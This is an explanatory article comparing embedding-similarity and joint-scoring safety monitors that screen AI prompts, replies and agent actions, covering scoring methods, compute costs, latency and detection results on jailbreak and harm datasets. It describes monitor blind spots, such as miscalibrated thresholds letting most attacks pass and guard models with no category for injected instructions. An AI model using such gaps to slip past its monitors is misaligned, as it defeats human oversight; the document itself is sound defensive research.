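# Embedding similarity and joint scoring as low-cost safety monitors for AI systems

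## How do embedding similarity and joint scoring each judge a text?

A safety monitor is a program that reads an AI system's traffic and flags what looks harmful. The traffic may be the prompts people send to a language model, the model's replies, or the commands it issues when it works as an agent, running software and opening web pages on someone's behalf. A company that screens everything pays to run the monitor on every text, so it has good reason to want a cheap one. One low-cost method, embedding similarity, turns each text into a list of numbers and measures how close that list is to the stored lists of known harmful texts. Another, joint scoring, runs the text through a model together with a reference, such as a written rule or a harmful example, and the model returns a single score.

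Security researchers usually call such a monitor a guardrail. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function that takes a prompt, a reply or the model's internal features and returns either "allow" or "block". This decision is normally based on a numerical score. For example, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes monitors that give an agent's messages a suspicion score from 1 to 10 and raise a flag once the score reaches a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold increases both recall, the share of harmful texts that the monitor flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of harmless texts that it flags.

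False positives do more damage when the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful, is low. Suppose 1% of 100,000 texts are harmful. A monitor with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 900 of the 1,000 harmful texts and also flags 990 of the 99,000 harmless ones. Its precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is only 47.6%. This example comes from *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), a paper on defences against AI-assisted deception. If only 0.1% of the texts are harmful, the same monitor catches 90 and raises 999 false alarms, so precision drops to about 8%. Bringing it back to about 47% would require a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is also the limiting factor for programs that watch computer systems for break-ins.

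Test sets usually contain a larger share of harmful texts than real traffic does, which can hide how many false alarms a monitor will raise in deployment. Many guardrail papers report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which changes with the proportion of harmful texts in the test set. Pramod and colleagues drop it for that reason and report recall under a fixed cap on false positives. Another common metric, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random harmful text scores higher than a random harmless one. It doesn't depend on the proportion of harmful texts, so it can't be used alone to estimate the number of false alarms in deployment. The false-positive rate may also differ between testing and deployment. OpenAI warns in *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* that error rates on its deliberately hard test cases are "not representative of average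 production traffic".

### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, that a model computes to represent a text. A bi-encoder is a model that embeds two texts separately and scores the pair by comparing their vectors.

An embedding model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An encoder, nearly always a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models), then produces one vector per token and adjusts each to reflect the surrounding tokens, so that "bank" beside "river" gets different numbers from "bank" beside "loan". Pooling merges these vectors into one, whatever the length of the text. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, tried three pooling methods: averaging all the token vectors, keeping the largest value at each vector position, or taking only the vector of a special marker at the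 start. They made averaging their default. Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019), in *Poly-encoders*, got slightly better results from the starting marker, so the choice seems to matter little once the model is suitably trained.

Next comes normalisation, which divides the vector by its own length, so that the length becomes 1 and only the direction remains. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

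cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the dot product, which multiplies the vectors position by position and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. After the vectors are normalised to length 1, the denominator is 1, so the dot product equals the cosine, as Khattab and Zaharia (2020) point out in *ColBERT*. The cosine ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher value means the vectors are closer in direction.

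To build a monitor from this, its owner runs a collection of known harmful texts through the encoder once and stores the vectors. That store is the exemplar bank. Each new text x then needs one pass through the encoder and a comparison with every stored vector eᵢ. A nearest-neighbour filter flags the text if the best match reaches the threshold τ:

flag x if maxᵢ cos(x, eᵢ) ≥ τ

In a two-dimensional example, the bank holds one harmful exemplar, (1, 0), and the threshold is 0.7. Text A has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and text B has (0.6, 0.8). All three vectors have length 1, so their dot products equal their cosine similarities. A scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8, and the filter flags it. B scores 0.6 and passes. The threshold corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees from the exemplar, while A is at about 37 degrees and B at about 53.

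Now the owner adds a second harmful exemplar, (0.96, 0.28). B's similarity to it is 0.6 × 0.96 + 0.8 × 0.28 = 0.8, so the filter flags B as well. With this rule and a fixed threshold, a growing bank can add flags but never remove one, because a single close entry is enough. That is a problem if B is in truth harmless, say a question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The remedy is to store harmless texts too, label every entry, and let the k nearest entries vote. With harmless exemplars at (0.28, 0.96) and (0, 1), the similarities are:

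| Exemplar | Label | Similarity to A | Similarity to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | harmful | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| (0.96, 0.28) | harmful | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| (0.28, 0.96) | harmless | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| (0, 1) | harmless | 0.60 | 0.80 |

With k = 3, two of A's three nearest entries are harmful, so the vote flags it. Two of B's three are harmless, so B passes, although it is no further from the harmful exemplars than before. Voting also has a weakness, because it classifies even a text that is far from every entry in the bank, whereas a threshold would not flag such a text.

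In *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) tested votes of this kind on jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's safety training. They looked up the 1, 3, 5 or 10 nearest stored prompts, counted jailbreaks as positive and harmless prompts as negative, and took the mean. Using one or ten neighbours worked best. Straight-line distance did far worse than cosine similarity, presumably because the vectors had not been scaled to length 1. On vectors of that length, the two measures pick identical neighbours, since the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos.

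This arithmetic is useful only if the encoder puts texts of similar meaning in similar directions, and encoders do not do that by default. Reimers and Gurevych started from BERT, a 2018 transformer encoder, and averaged its token vectors. The resulting similarities had an average correlation of 0.55 with human ratings of sentence similarity, below the 0.61 from averaging GloVe vectors, an older method that ignores context. They then trained two copies of BERT with shared weights on about a million sentence pairs, labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation rose to 0.75. They wanted to speed up search. Finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences took about 65 hours when BERT had to process every pair together, and about five seconds with separate embeddings, the design from which modern embedding filters descend.

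Some software companies now sell the filter ready-made, as part of the gateways that pass requests from a company's applications to language models. API7's *Semantic Screening Guardrails* describes the version in its AISIX gateway. The operator lists deny examples, such as a demand that the model forget its system prompt, and the gateway blocks any text whose similarity to any one of them reaches the threshold. The operator can also add an allow list, and the gateway then blocks any text that resembles none of its entries. If a text matches both lists, the gateway blocks it. AISIX embeds each user message separately because a short attack would barely change the embedding of a long, ordinary conversation. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guard* works in nearly the same way, with lists of denied and allowed phrases.

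WSO2 sets a default threshold of 0.65 for every embedding provider and advises users to adjust it from there, while API7 has no default and rejects a deny list that comes without a threshold. API7's own tests support this requirement. On 1 September 2026, the company ran the same 250 test prompts through five embedding models and compared them with a list of forbidden examples. According to API7's *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*, the highest score for a harmless, wholly unrelated English request was 0.198 on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 0.542 on Google's gemini-embedding-001. A threshold of 0.55 blocked none of the 40 harmless prompts on the OpenAI model and 22 of them on the Google model.

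Embedding models score similarity on different scales because of how they are trained. A common training objective shows the model an anchor text, a matching text and a non-matching text, and penalises it unless the match lies closer to the anchor than the non-match does by some margin. This trains the model to rank texts but doesn't determine whether unrelated texts score around 0.2 or around 0.5. A threshold copied to another model can also miss attacks without anyone noticing. WSO2's sample configuration names text-embedding-3-small, and on that model the median attack in API7's English tests scored 0.448, so a filter left at 0.65 would have missed at least half of those attacks. Other phrase lists would give other scores, so this result doesn't measure WSO2's product, but it is reason enough to remeasure the threshold whenever the embedding model changes.

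### Joint scoring

A cross-encoder processes two texts together and returns one score for the pair. In the version Humeau and colleagues describe, the program joins the texts end to end, with special markers at the boundaries, and feeds the result to a single transformer. In every layer, the transformer uses attention to update each token's vector with a weighted mixture of the other tokens' vectors, with weights computed from the tokens themselves. Because both texts are in one sequence, every word of one can affect how the model processes every word of the other. The program then multiplies the first marker's final vector, which draws on both texts, by a learned set of weights to get the score.

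A bi-encoder converts each text into a vector separately, then compares the vectors. If the exemplar is "How do I build a pipe bomb?" and the new text is "How do I recognise a pipe bomb?", the new text's vector must capture the difference between building and recognising without reference to the exemplar. It must also capture that difference strongly enough to affect a comparison dominated by "pipe bomb". Any detail lost in pooling is unavailable for the comparison. A cross-encoder reads both texts together, with no pooling step between them, so it can compare the two verbs directly.

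Reimers and Gurevych found this difference in a test on political arguments, where a pair counted as similar only if both arguments made the same claim for the same reason. When the training and test arguments covered the same topics, the cross-encoder and their bi-encoder had nearly equal correlations of 0.75 and 0.74. On a topic absent from training, the correlations fell to 0.57 for the cross-encoder and 0.51 for the bi-encoder. Reimers and Gurevych attribute the gap to attention, which lets the cross-encoder compare the two arguments word by word, whereas the bi-encoder must place each unfamiliar argument correctly in the embedding space without using the other. The data covered only three topics, so the size of the gap is a rough estimate.

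A model that reads two texts jointly may still need training on the specific task to judge the right thing. In *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024) tested monitors for flagging user prompts that stray from the job a developer has set for a chatbot. A ready-made cross-encoder for sentence similarity caught 93% of the stray prompts, but only 53% of its flags were correct. After further training on the task, the same model reached 99% on both measures, though the test prompts came from the same generator as the training data.

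Like the bi-encoder, the cross-encoder came to monitoring from search. In *Passage Re-ranking with BERT*, Nogueira and Cho (2019) used a keyword method to fetch 1,000 candidate passages for each query. BERT then processed the query together with each passage and returned the probability that the passage was relevant. On a large set of real search queries, this raised the ranking score from 16.7 with the keyword method alone to 36.5. Monitoring uses the same two-stage pattern in a cascade, where a stage that needs little compute selects which texts go on to a stage that needs more.

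In a monitor, the second text can be a harmful example, as in the pipe-bomb case, but then the model must run once for every example in the bank. It can also be a label or a written policy, which needs fewer runs because one policy may cover what would take thousands of examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that uses a written policy. The developer supplies the policy and the content to check, and the model writes out its reasoning and then a verdict. The developer can change the policy by editing its text, without retraining the model.

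A smaller model can do something similar with labels. Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *GLiNER Guard*, built a compact encoder that reads a list of label names and the text in one sequence and scores every label in a single pass. Papers in this line of work call this a uni-encoder. *The Million-Label NER* (2026), which is about finding names of people, places and the like in text, describes it as putting the labels in front of the text with a marker before each label. Minko and colleagues also built a bi-encoder version, which embeds the labels separately and stores the results. The choice between comparing a text with labels or examples is therefore separate from the choice of whether to read them together with the text, since both labels and examples can be stored as vectors.

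A classifier can also judge a text without being given a second one. OpenAI describes its older safety classifiers as models trained on thousands of examples that people had labeled safe or unsafe under a policy. The classifier isn't given the policy and learns it only from the labels, so changing the policy requires retraining. OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still be more accurate than gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads the policy directly.

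A guard model is any language model or encoder trained to judge whether a text breaks a safety policy. It can take the policy as input or learn it in training, and many guard models do both. Pramod and colleagues describe Meta's Llama Guard 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard as models that take a policy as input and output "safe" or "unsafe", but such models are often tied to the categories of harm they learned in training. The guard models in their tests had no category for an agent that follows instructions hidden in a web page or an email. A guard model that has only a learned policy is not strictly a cross-encoder, because it doesn't compare the text with anything. It still counts as joint scoring because a model trained for this task processes the full text, without first reducing it to a general-purpose vector.

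### Designs in between

An embedding classifier uses embeddings without an exemplar bank. Its owner embeds a set of labelled texts and trains a small classifier on the vectors. In the simplest case, the classifier is a weighted sum of the numbers in the embedding, with a cut-off. The monitor does not compare new texts with the labelled examples when it runs, so adding a harmful example means training again, whereas a nearest-neighbour filter would need only one more row in its bank. However, the classifier can learn which directions in the embedding space matter for harm and ignore the rest, while cosine similarity treats all directions alike.

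Late interaction, the design that Khattab and Zaharia introduced with ColBERT, keeps the bank but skips the pooling into one vector. It stores one vector per token. To score a new text q against a stored text d, the program finds for each token of q the most similar token of d, and adds up those best similarities:

S(q, d) = Σᵢ maxⱼ (qᵢ · dⱼ)

The encoder still processes the two texts separately, so the program can compute the stored vectors in advance, but the comparison now happens token by token. For the two pipe-bomb questions, most tokens would have a near-perfect match, but "recognise" would have a weaker one, which would lower one of the seven or eight terms in the sum. Humeau and colleagues' poly-encoder is a different compromise. It represents the new text with several vectors and the stored text with one, and uses the stored vector to weight the new text's vectors.

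Many systems called embedding guardrails are embedding classifiers, or something even less like a nearest-neighbour filter. For example, Chua and colleagues call one of their monitors a bi-encoder. It encodes the chatbot's instructions and the user's prompt separately, but then adds layers in which each attends to the other, and finishes with a trained classifier. It caught 95% of the off-topic prompts, but it would be misleading to credit that result to vector similarity. A nearest-neighbour vote, which they ran as a baseline, caught 63%, and plain cosine similarity between instructions and prompt caught 42%. The vote had only six stored examples, while the bi-encoder was trained on over two million pairs, so these results are weak evidence of how well a vote with many more examples would do.

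Galinkin and Sablotny offer a fairer comparison because they ran both designs on the same embeddings, from NVIDIA's NV-Embed. The single nearest neighbour caught 88% of jailbreaks at a false-positive rate of 3.1%, and a small neural network caught 87% at 2.4%, which is close to a tie. The test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts. The best-known result in their paper, an F1 of 0.96 on a dataset called JailbreakHub, comes from a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) using a different embedding model. The researchers behind JailbreakHub also gathered most of the training data. On ToxicChat, a set of chatbot prompts from elsewhere, the same forest missed 81% of the jailbreaks. Galinkin and Sablotny report no results for the nearest-neighbour filter on either dataset.

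## What does each method cost when every message is screened?

Most of a monitor's cost comes from running its model, so the quantity to count is passes, where one pass means that the model reads one sequence from start to end. Suppose a company has N texts to screen and M harmful exemplars to compare them with. A bi-encoder reads each text once and each exemplar once, then compares the vectors:

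bi-encoder: N + M passes, plus N × M vector comparisons

A cross-encoder can't reuse its work in this way, because its score depends on both texts at once. It has to read every text again with every exemplar:

cross-encoder: N × M passes

When N is much larger than M, the ratio between the two counts is close to M. With a bank of 1,000 exemplars, the cross-encoder therefore needs about 1,000 times as much compute as embedding similarity.

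Comparing 10 million logged texts with 1,000 exemplars takes 10,001,000 passes with the bi-encoder and 10 billion with the cross-encoder. Minko and colleagues ran the joint version of GLiNER Guard at 193.6 requests per second on one A100, a data-centre GPU, with many requests arriving together. At that speed, 10 million passes would take about 14 hours and 10 billion would take nearly 20 months. The 20-month figure is probably an underestimate, because their model processed each text with a list of labels, and a pair of full texts would usually be longer.

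The N × M vector comparisons also number 10 billion, but each takes little computation. With 384-dimensional vectors, a common size for small embedding models, comparing one text with 1,000 exemplars takes 384,000 multiplications. An encoder with 33 million parameters needs up to 3.3 billion multiplications to embed a 100-token text, so the comparisons add about 0.01% to the work.

Storage is modest too. At 4 bytes per number, 10 million vectors of 384 numbers take up about 15 GB, and the bank takes up only 1.5 MB. A live filter can discard each text's vector after the check, so only a company that wants to search its old traffic later needs the 15 GB.

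Measured times mostly fit this picture. In *Reflex-Guard*, Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) timed seven classifiers on a T4, an older and weaker GPU than the A100. All seven used the same 33-million-parameter encoder, which took 35.3 milliseconds per prompt, and the fastest classifier added 2.3. The nearest-neighbour vote was one of the slower options, with a median time of 72 milliseconds for the whole pipeline, against 41 for logistic regression, which is a weighted sum with a cut-off. With 26,000 stored examples, the vote should need only about 0.3% as much arithmetic as the encoder, so the extra 31 milliseconds is probably due to the software, and a library built for vector search should remove most of it. The paper reports two sets of average latencies that differ by up to 29 milliseconds for the same classifier, but the vote is slower than the same four classifiers in both.

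### One fixed policy needs one pass per text

The 1,000-fold gap exists only when the joint model must process each text with each exemplar. If it scores the text against one fixed policy or a short list of labels, it needs one pass per text, the same as the bi-encoder. The compute required then depends on the size of the model and the length of its input.

GLiNER Guard provides the best available comparison because its two compact versions are nearly the same size, with 145 million parameters in the bi-encoder and 147 million in the joint version. Minko and colleagues ran both on an A100, one request at a time, and measured 0.019 seconds per request for the bi-encoder and 0.020 for the joint version. That is 54 and 51 requests per second, a difference of about 6%.

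Chua and colleagues found a somewhat larger gap with their off-topic monitors. On a T4, their bi-encoder processed 2,216 pairs of chatbot instructions and user prompts per minute, about 15% more than their cross-encoder's 1,919.

The two models differ in size as well as method, which makes their speeds hard to compare directly. The bi-encoder adds extra attention layers to a base model with 33 million parameters, while the cross-encoder starts from RoBERTa-base, which has about 125 million. The cross-encoder was only slightly slower even though its base model is nearly four times as large, which suggests that fixed overheads take up much of the time when a GPU processes one short text at a time.

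Both methods need more than one pass when a message is long. Minko and colleagues trained GLiNER Guard on sequences of at most 384 tokens, and many small embedding models cut off input after 256 or 512. The owner then has to split a long text into windows and score each one. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, used windows of about 256 tokens that overlap by 64. With those windows, a prompt of 6,400 tokens needs 33 passes, and a joint model has to process its labels again in each one.

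### Generative guard models

Many guard models are language models that write their verdict as text. Such a model reads the policy and the message in one pass, then needs a further pass for each token it writes:

latency ≈ reading time + (tokens written × time per token)

If each token took 5 milliseconds to generate, a one-word verdict would add almost no delay, while 300 tokens of reasoning would add 1.5 seconds. The length of the answer can therefore affect the delay more than the size of the model does.

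The A100 tests by Minko and colleagues included two generative guards of similar size. YuFeng-XGuard, with 8 billion parameters, took 0.051 seconds per request, and WildGuard, with 7 billion, took 0.744. WildGuard writes out three judgments: whether the request is harmful, whether the reply is a refusal and whether the reply is harmful. That probably explains part of the 15-fold difference, and the serving software may explain some of the rest. The two guards took 2.5 and 37 times as long as GLiNER Guard's joint version.

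A monitor can also use a language model without having it write anything. *kNNGuard* runs the incoming prompt through an unmodified language model once and compares the model's internal vectors with those of a small labelled bank. It combines the result with an ordinary nearest-neighbour vote on embeddings. According to Mindgard's *kNNGuard* (2026), a summary by the security company that helped develop it, this takes about 47 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 126 and 454.6 milliseconds for two generative guards from NVIDIA. These are the developer's own measurements, and they show that much of a generative guard's delay can come from writing the answer, since kNNGuard also runs a language model.

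NVIDIA uses the term "decision models" for models that return one decision with probabilities instead of generated text. NVIDIA (2026) estimates that checking everything an agent sends, receives or does could take tens or even hundreds of decisions in a session. If the agent has to wait for each of 100 checks, a monitor that takes 0.020 seconds per check adds 2 seconds to the session, and one that takes 0.744 seconds adds about 74 seconds. NVIDIA reports that its new Groq 3 LPX hardware cuts the median latency of a decision 11-fold for Gemma 4 31B, a large language model, and about 17-fold for ModernBERT, an encoder. These are the vendor's own figures. GLiNER Guard is built on a multilingual relative of ModernBERT, so similar hardware could speed up small encoders as well as large guards, and might not close the gap between them.

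The broadest recent latency test of generative guards is Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*. The benchmarking firm produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, whose Nemotron guards are among the models tested, but describes the analysis as independent. It sent each model 450 prompts, one at a time, after 20 warm-up requests, and timed the full response. All the models ran on B200-class GPUs, two generations newer than the A100, except for OpenAI's moderation service, which the firm could reach only over the internet. Only that service's latency figure therefore includes network delay.

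### Latency, throughput and money

A server can increase throughput, the number of requests it completes per second, by processing requests in batches, but this increases latency, the time each request takes. Serving one request at a time, GLiNER Guard's joint version took 20 milliseconds per request and completed 51 per second. Under heavy load, with batches of up to 64, Minko and colleagues measured 193.6 requests per second, but the median request took 480 milliseconds and the slowest 1% took at least 900. They don't report results under heavy load for the bi-encoder.

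Average latency also doesn't show how long the slowest requests take. In *Reflex-Guard*, logistic regression had a median latency of 41 milliseconds, but its 99th percentile, the time within which 99% of requests finish, was 326 milliseconds. That figure comes from only 100 prompts, so one or two slow requests determine it, but users notice such delays even if they are rare.

How long users wait for the monitor depends on whether it checks prompts or replies. As Artificial Analysis points out, a check on the user's prompt can run alongside the main model, which hides much of the delay. A check on the reply may force the company to hold back text the model has already written. In tests of its own guardrail toolkit, NVIDIA found that the first layer of checks added about half a second on average and that later layers added little. As it added more checks, throughput fell about 13%, from 112.9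 to 98.7 tokens per second.

The cost of screening depends more on throughput than on latency, because a company pays for GPU time whether or not anyone is waiting. The table below assumes a price of $2 per GPU-hour and uses the speeds from Minko and colleagues for processing one message at a time.

| Monitor | Requests per second | GPU-hours for 10 million texts | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
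| GLiNER Guard, bi-encoder | 54 | 51 | $103 |
| GLiNER Guard, joint version | 51 | 54 | $109 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 20 | 139 | $278 |
| WildGuard | 1.3 | 2,137 | $4,274 |

Batching on a busy server would cut the joint version to about 14 GPU-hours, or $29. Generative models usually gain from batching too, so the table probably overstates their cost as well. However, a live service must pay for enough GPUs to cover its busiest periods. Ten million texts a day is 116 per second on average, which one A100 could handle with the joint version, but traffic at twice the average would need two.

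Human review can cost far more than GPUs. If nearly all of the 10 million texts are harmless, a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 100,000 false alarms. Reviewing them at one minute each and $30 an hour would cost $50,000, or 50 cents per alarm. On these assumptions, YuFeng-XGuard costs $169 more than the joint version but would make up the difference if it prevented about 340 false alarms, or one per 29,000 texts. The $6 difference between the two versions of GLiNER Guard equals the cost of reviewing 12 false alarms. A company that reviews its flags by hand should care more about small differences in accuracy than in speed.

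### Where stored vectors still save work

Separate encoding has an advantage when one text has to be checked against many labels. GLiNER Guard's joint version rereads all its labels with every text. Suppose a text has 100 tokens and each label takes 4. With 20 labels, the sequence has 180 tokens. With 1,000 labels, it would have 4,100, far beyond the 384 tokens used in training. Only about 71 labels fit alongside the text within that length, so the joint version would need 15 passes. The bi-encoder needs one pass for the text, however many label vectors it has stored. Minko and colleagues, who developed GLiNER Guard, recommend their bi-encoder when the labels are numerous, differ between customers or change often.

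If 1,000 customers each have their own 20 labels, joint scoring only has to check each message against its customer's 20, so having many customers does not by itself increase the computation per message. The stored vectors save substantial computation only when each policy is long or every message must be checked against many policies. Some generative guards can also reuse computation in these cases. They process text from left to right, so if the policy comes first, its internal vectors don't depend on the message, and the server can store them. GLiNER Guard's joint version can't do this because its labels and text attend to each other.

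Stored vectors also let a company check whether anyone has used a newly discovered attack before. The company embeds one example of the attack and compares it with the 10 million vectors in its log. This takes 3.84 billion multiplications, about as many as embedding a 100-token text, and should take seconds at most if the 15 GB of vectors is already in memory. A joint model would have to process all 10 million texts again, which takes about 14 hours at GLiNER Guard's batched speed. At the assumed price, that costs $29, which is affordable for an occasional search, but the delay matters if the attack is still going on. The company can also use the joint model on only the 1,000 closest matches from the vector search, which takes about five seconds.

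The company loses this saving when it changes its embedding model. Vectors from different models aren't comparable, so the company must embed the whole log again before searching it.

Comparing the new example with every entry is still practical at 10 million vectors. A log of a billion would take up 1.5 TB, and searching all of it for every query would be slow. Approximate nearest-neighbour search avoids most of the comparisons. One common method groups the vectors into clusters in advance and stores the centre of each. A search finds the centres nearest to the query, then compares the query only with the vectors in those clusters. With 100,000 clusters of 10,000 vectors each, searching 50 clusters takes 600,000 comparisons (100,000 with centres and 500,000 with vectors) instead of a billion. Another method links each vector to some of its neighbours and follows those links towards the query.

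These shortcuts sometimes miss a close match. A vector near the edge of its cluster may be very similar to the query, but the search will skip it if the cluster's centre is too far away. The search's recall is the share of true nearest neighbours it returns, which is separate from the monitor's own recall. Searching more clusters finds more neighbours but takes longer. If an exact search of the log would find 80% of past uses of an attack, and the approximate search returns 95% of those matches, the company finds 76% of past uses.

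The loss from missed neighbours may be smaller in live screening, because a harmful text often has several close exemplars and a threshold filter needs to find only one. As long as the filter computes the final similarities exactly, a missed neighbour can remove a flag but never add one. With a vote among the k nearest entries, a more distant entry takes the missing one's place, which can either add or remove a flag. An exact search of 1,000 exemplars takes almost no compute, so there is no reason to accept either risk for a bank of that size.

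### Updating a bank and retraining a classifier

Adding an exemplar to a bank takes one encoder pass, while fine-tuning a guard model means retraining it, testing it and replacing the running version. The abstract of *kNNGuard* (Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan, 2026) describes building a bank as several orders of magnitude faster than adapting established guardrails. Mindgard's details support a smaller figure. Building a bank from 13,854 prompts took 6.89 minutes, while fine-tuning the same base model took 6.97 hours, about 61 times as long. The recommended bank took 7.95 seconds to build, but it holds only 100 examples, so part of the larger speed-up comes from using less data.

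An embedding classifier can be retrained on stored vectors without running the encoder again, which usually takes seconds or minutes if the classifier is a simple weighted sum. A guard that takes a written policy as input needs no training when the policy changes. For all these monitors, much of the work is finding examples, agreeing on their labels and testing the result.

A bank of exemplars is easy to update when a change is urgent, but each new harmful exemplar can cause false alarms. Before adding one, the owner can quickly search the stored log of old traffic with it to see how many harmless texts it would have flagged. The owner also needs to review old exemplars, since some may duplicate others or reflect an outdated policy.

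The bank must also resemble the traffic. Ronchetti tested kNNGuard on harmful and harmless prompts of more than 1,000 tokens, using a bank of prompts no longer than 256. The part of the system that uses ordinary embeddings had an area under the ROC curve of 0.785. Using a second bank of longer examples for every prompt over 256 tokens raised this to 0.894 with no added latency. The embedding model processes only the first 256 tokens of any text, so length alone can't explain the gain. Long prompts probably also begin differently from short ones.

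The same change can lower a monitor's score on another task. Ronchetti also used kNNGuard to detect answers that a source passage doesn't support. On inputs of 257 to 1,000 tokens, the part that uses the language model's internal vectors scored 0.710 with the short bank, 0.649 with separate short and long banks, and 0.853 with one bank of mixed lengths. Updating a bank takes seconds of computing, but the owner still has to test each change on the task the monitor performs.

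## Which method detects more when both are tested on the same data?

Embedding models and joint models trained on the same task detect nearly the same amount of harm in the few safety tests that compare them directly. Without this training, both make many errors, and their recall depends heavily on the threshold. Joint models remain clearly better mainly on tasks that depend on how the details of two texts relate, such as checking whether an answer agrees with its source.

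A fair test would use the same base model, training data, test texts and false-positive rate for both methods, and would change only whether the model reads the two texts together. None of the safety tests below meets all these conditions, though GLiNER Guard comes closest.

### After training on the task

Minko and colleagues built both compact versions of GLiNER Guard on mmBERT-small, a multilingual encoder, and trained them with identical settings on the same 467,273 examples. Across five sets of test texts, three of prompts and two of model replies, the bi-encoder averaged an F1 of 74.3 and the joint version 73.8. The table below gives the F1 scores on prompts for both versions and for four other monitors they ran on the same texts. Aegis 2.0 is a general safety dataset, StrongReject is a collection of requests a model should refuse, and PolyGuard is a multilingual safety test.

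| Monitor | Parameters | Aegis 2.0 | StrongReject | PolyGuard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiNER Guard, bi-encoder | 145 million | 80.2 | 97.7 | 69.5 | 82.5 |
| GLiNER Guard, joint version | 147 million | 80.2 | 98.5 | 66.2 | 81.6 |
| GLiNER2 Multi, not built for safety | 209 million | 71.4 | 95.7 | 60.3 | 75.8 |
| DeBERTa, trained on prompt injection | 184 million | 33.9 | 0.6 | 43.5 | 26.0 |
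| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 77.2 | 98.5 | 68.5 | 81.4 |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 8 billion | 86.4 | 100.0 | 85.8 | 90.7 |

The joint version and the bi-encoder tie on Aegis 2.0, the joint version leads slightly on StrongReject, and the bi-encoder leads by 3.3 points on PolyGuard. Minko and colleagues report one score per model with no margin of error, so a difference of a point or less is best treated as a tie.

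F1 also gives only part of the answer, because a monitor can get the same score with more misses and fewer false alarms. StrongReject is an exception if it contains only harmful requests, as in its published form. Precision is then always 100%, and the F1 scores correspond to a recall of 95.5% for the bi-encoder and 97.0% for the joint version. For the other two sets, there's no way to tell which version catches more at the same false-positive rate. Aegis is also a fairly easy test for both versions, because their training data included its training portion.

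The differences between the other rows are much larger. The DeBERTa classifier also uses joint scoring and is larger than either version of GLiNER Guard, but it missed nearly every request in StrongReject. Its developers trained it to detect prompt injection, meaning instructions planted in a text to hijack the model that reads it. StrongReject therefore isn't a fair test of the classifier's intended use, but the result does show that joint scoring helps little with a kind of harm that the training left out. YuFeng-XGuard scores at least 8 points higher on average than both versions of GLiNER Guard, but it has about 55 times as many parameters and was trained on different data.

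The bi-encoder probably loses so little here because a label such as "unsafe" has almost no detail to compare with the text. In the pipe-bomb example, by contrast, the details of both texts mattered. A label like this is also the same for every text, so its stored vector works much like a classifier's weights, and training can teach the encoder to keep the information that classifier uses when it pools the text.

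(Minko and colleagues abbreviate their models as "GLiGuard", which is also the name of an unrelated system. *GLiGuard* (2026) describes an encoder that takes its labels as input tokens together with the text, so its scores offer no comparison between the two methods.)

In their older test, from November 2024, Chua and colleagues found that joint reading detected slightly more off-topic prompts than comparing embeddings. On 17,201 synthetic pairs of chatbot instructions and user prompts, the trained cross-encoder had a recall of 0.99 and the trained bi-encoder 0.95. Both had a precision of 0.99, so the cross-encoder's extra detections did not come from raising more false alarms. On 29,635 pairs written by a different language model, Llama 3.1 405B, the cross-encoder's recall was 0.94 and the bi-encoder's was 0.90. On 326 pairs from Gemini and Claude models, both had a recall of 0.99.

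The order reversed when they moved to harmful prompts from other collections:

| Test set | Recall, cross-encoder | Recall, bi-encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic pairs | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| HarmBench | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| TrustLLM | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Harmful prompts specific to Singapore | 0.74 | 0.86 |

The test has too many confounds to show that embeddings cope better with unfamiliar data. The last three sets, as Chua and colleagues used them, have no harmless prompts. A monitor that flagged everything would score 1.00 on all three, so the bi-encoder may simply flag more prompts. JailbreakBench does include harmless prompts, and the bi-encoder's advantage there looks real. Its precision was 0.84 against 0.76, and its area under the ROC curve was 0.92 against 0.80.

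Even that result concerns relevance more than harm. Chua and colleagues paired each harmful prompt with the instructions of a randomly chosen chatbot and counted the prompt as off-topic. A harmless request, such as asking a tax assistant for a cake recipe, would be just as off-topic. They don't explain how they paired the harmless JailbreakBench prompts with instructions. If those pairings were also random, many of the harmless prompts were off-topic too, and a monitor trained to detect off-topic prompts would have been marked wrong for correctly flagging them.

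The models also differ in more than the method. The "bi-encoder" is partly a joint model because of its added attention layers, and its base is about a quarter the size of the cross-encoder's. In this test, the bi-encoder accepted up to 1,024 tokens, while RoBERTa-base, the cross-encoder's base, takes about 512 for both texts combined, so long instructions could have pushed part of the user's prompt out of the cross-encoder's input. Any of these differences could explain the reversal.

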